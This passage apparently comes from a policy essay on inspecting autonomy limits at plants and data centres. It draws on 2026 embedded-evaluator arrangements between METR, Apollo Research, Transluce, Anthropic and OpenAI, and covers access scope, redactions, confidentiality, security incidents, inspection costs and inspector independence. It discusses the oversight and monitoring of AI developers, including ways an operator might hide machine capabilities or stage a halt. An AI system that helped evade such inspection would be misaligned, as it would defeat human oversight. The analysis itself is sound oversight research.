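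An autonomy regulator would need something like level 4 access, because its main concern is that an operator might hide what its machines can do. But Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Counting people and robots may be practical much sooner than the rest of the inspection, but inspecting control software would raise many of the same problems as auditing an AI model. The audits Brundage and colleagues propose would examine computing hardware, but their list of risks does not cover whether a facility needs its technicians. It consists of misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

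The evaluation group METR has had increasing access to AI companies. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that it relied only on Anthropic's own internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though the company redacted nothing.

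Anthropic announced broader terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, and compares the researchers to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

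OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access as well. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, and that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

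| Arrangement | Access | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of the company's risk teams | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |
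| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The assessors publish their own reports in all three cases. Anthropic cannot veto METR's report, and METR may comment publicly on whether each redaction was justified. OpenAI may ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access.

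Apollo Research's terms on interviews would be a poor model for an autonomy regulator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Under the same terms, if a technician told an inspector that a plant had staged a halt, the company could keep the accusation out of the report unless the inspector found other evidence.

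The regulator and the operator also have to interpret the scope of access in the same way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described work that would cover training, evaluations and internal use of models. Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had interpreted this as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that other researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. A law that promised inspectors "reasonable access" to a chip plant might lead to the same argument, so it should list the rooms, records and systems that inspectors may see.

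None of the announced assessments covers physical operations such as maintenance, robotics or data-centre staffing. AI companies rent much of their computing from other companies, so they could not always let inspectors into the data centres they use, even if they wanted to. A regulator would therefore need authority over whoever owns and runs the building.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest this work comes to measuring human dependence. It estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic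 was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Anthropic cooperated with this study and had no licence at stake, but the study's answer was still very uncertain. An autonomy regulator might find physical work easier to measure than research, because a technician either replaced a part or did not.

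### The operators' objections

Operators would object that inspectors could leak or steal valuable secrets. A chipmaker's process recipes took years to develop, and an inspector who also visited its competitors would be well placed to carry them between companies. For a similar reason, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about its research, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

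A committee of the British parliament asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic refused, though its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason for withholding commercial information from the public did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

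Byrne's argument supports inspector-only viewing, in which officials see everything relevant but publish only their conclusions. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar with secret centrifuge designs. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire.

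If only inspectors can view the evidence, outsiders have to trust them. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of AI risk is too immature for this, because evaluators have no settled methods to apply and nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Methods for measuring dependence on human staff are no more settled. A regulator could publish its procedures and results without revealing the plant's secrets, for example by reporting that machines completed 12 of the 40 repairs it tested. It could also have a second team, with the same access, repeat some inspections without knowing the first team's findings.

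Security is a separate objection, because the regulator would hold information about many plants in one place. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system, and traders used the stolen company announcements before they became public. METR (2026) reported two incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

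One precaution is to limit what each inspector knows. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers directly involved learn about unreleased models, which they refer to by codenames. Another precaution is to keep sensitive files at the plant. If inspectors read them on the operator's computers, however, the operator could see which files they opened and work out what they suspected. A computer that belonged to the regulator but never left the site would avoid this, and both sides could seal its case between visits.

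Automated logs would let the regulator collect less data. Each night, the plant's computer could calculate a short code from that day's maintenance log and the previous day's code, and send the regulator only the new code, which would be useless to a thief. If the operator later changed an entry, the log would no longer produce the same code when an inspector checked it. This would stop the operator from rewriting last year's repair records after a surprise visit without being detected, but it could not show that the entries were true to begin with. Inspectors would still have to check some of them against returned parts and interviews.

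The cost of ordinary inspections is a weaker objection. In the earlier example, a data centre with 10,000 servers earned $160,000 an hour. If two full-time inspectors cost $300,000 each a year, including travel and overheads, together they would cost less per year than the site earns in four hours. Forty inspectors could visit each of 1,000 plants four times a year for $12 million, or $12,000 per plant. Operators would have a stronger case against the cost of withdrawal tests.

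### Skills, pay and independence

An inspection team would need several skills that few people have all of. A control engineer would examine the software, a robotics engineer would judge what the machines could do after an update, and an accountant would compare purchases with inventory. Former technicians would probably be best at noticing when a repair was staged, but they might have friends at the facility or own shares in the company.

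In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) raises several objections about embedded evaluators, including their personal ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also thinks that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's right to publish gives some protection, because it could tell the public if Anthropic withdrew its access. But an operator under an autonomy limit might accept bad publicity to avoid losing its licence, so a regulator's access should not depend on the operator's consent.

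The operator should not choose its inspectors. It could reasonably object to one who had recently worked for a competitor, but a general right to refuse inspectors would be easy to abuse. In 2023 Iran barred several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced enrichment inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed.

Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research study, although it accepted free use of the company's AI models for its analysis, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. Charities can support a few such projects, but probably not hundreds of inspectors. A regulator could charge every licensed plant a fee and pay inspectors from the common fund, as in the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. A plant's fee should not depend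 on what the inspectors find.

Salaries would also have to compete with those in the industry. The main US federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, much less than AI companies offer experienced engineers. Congress has let several financial regulators set higher pay, and could do the same here. Otherwise the agency might train inspectors for two years and then lose them to the companies they had inspected.

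An inspector who hopes for a job at a plant has a reason to be lenient with it. American law bars some senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, so that people who have just left a company do not audit it either. Inspectors would accept a one-year ban more easily if the regulator paid part of their salary during it. The regulator could also move inspectors between plants every few years, as nuclear regulators do with their resident inspectors, though each new inspector would need time to learn what normal work there looked like.
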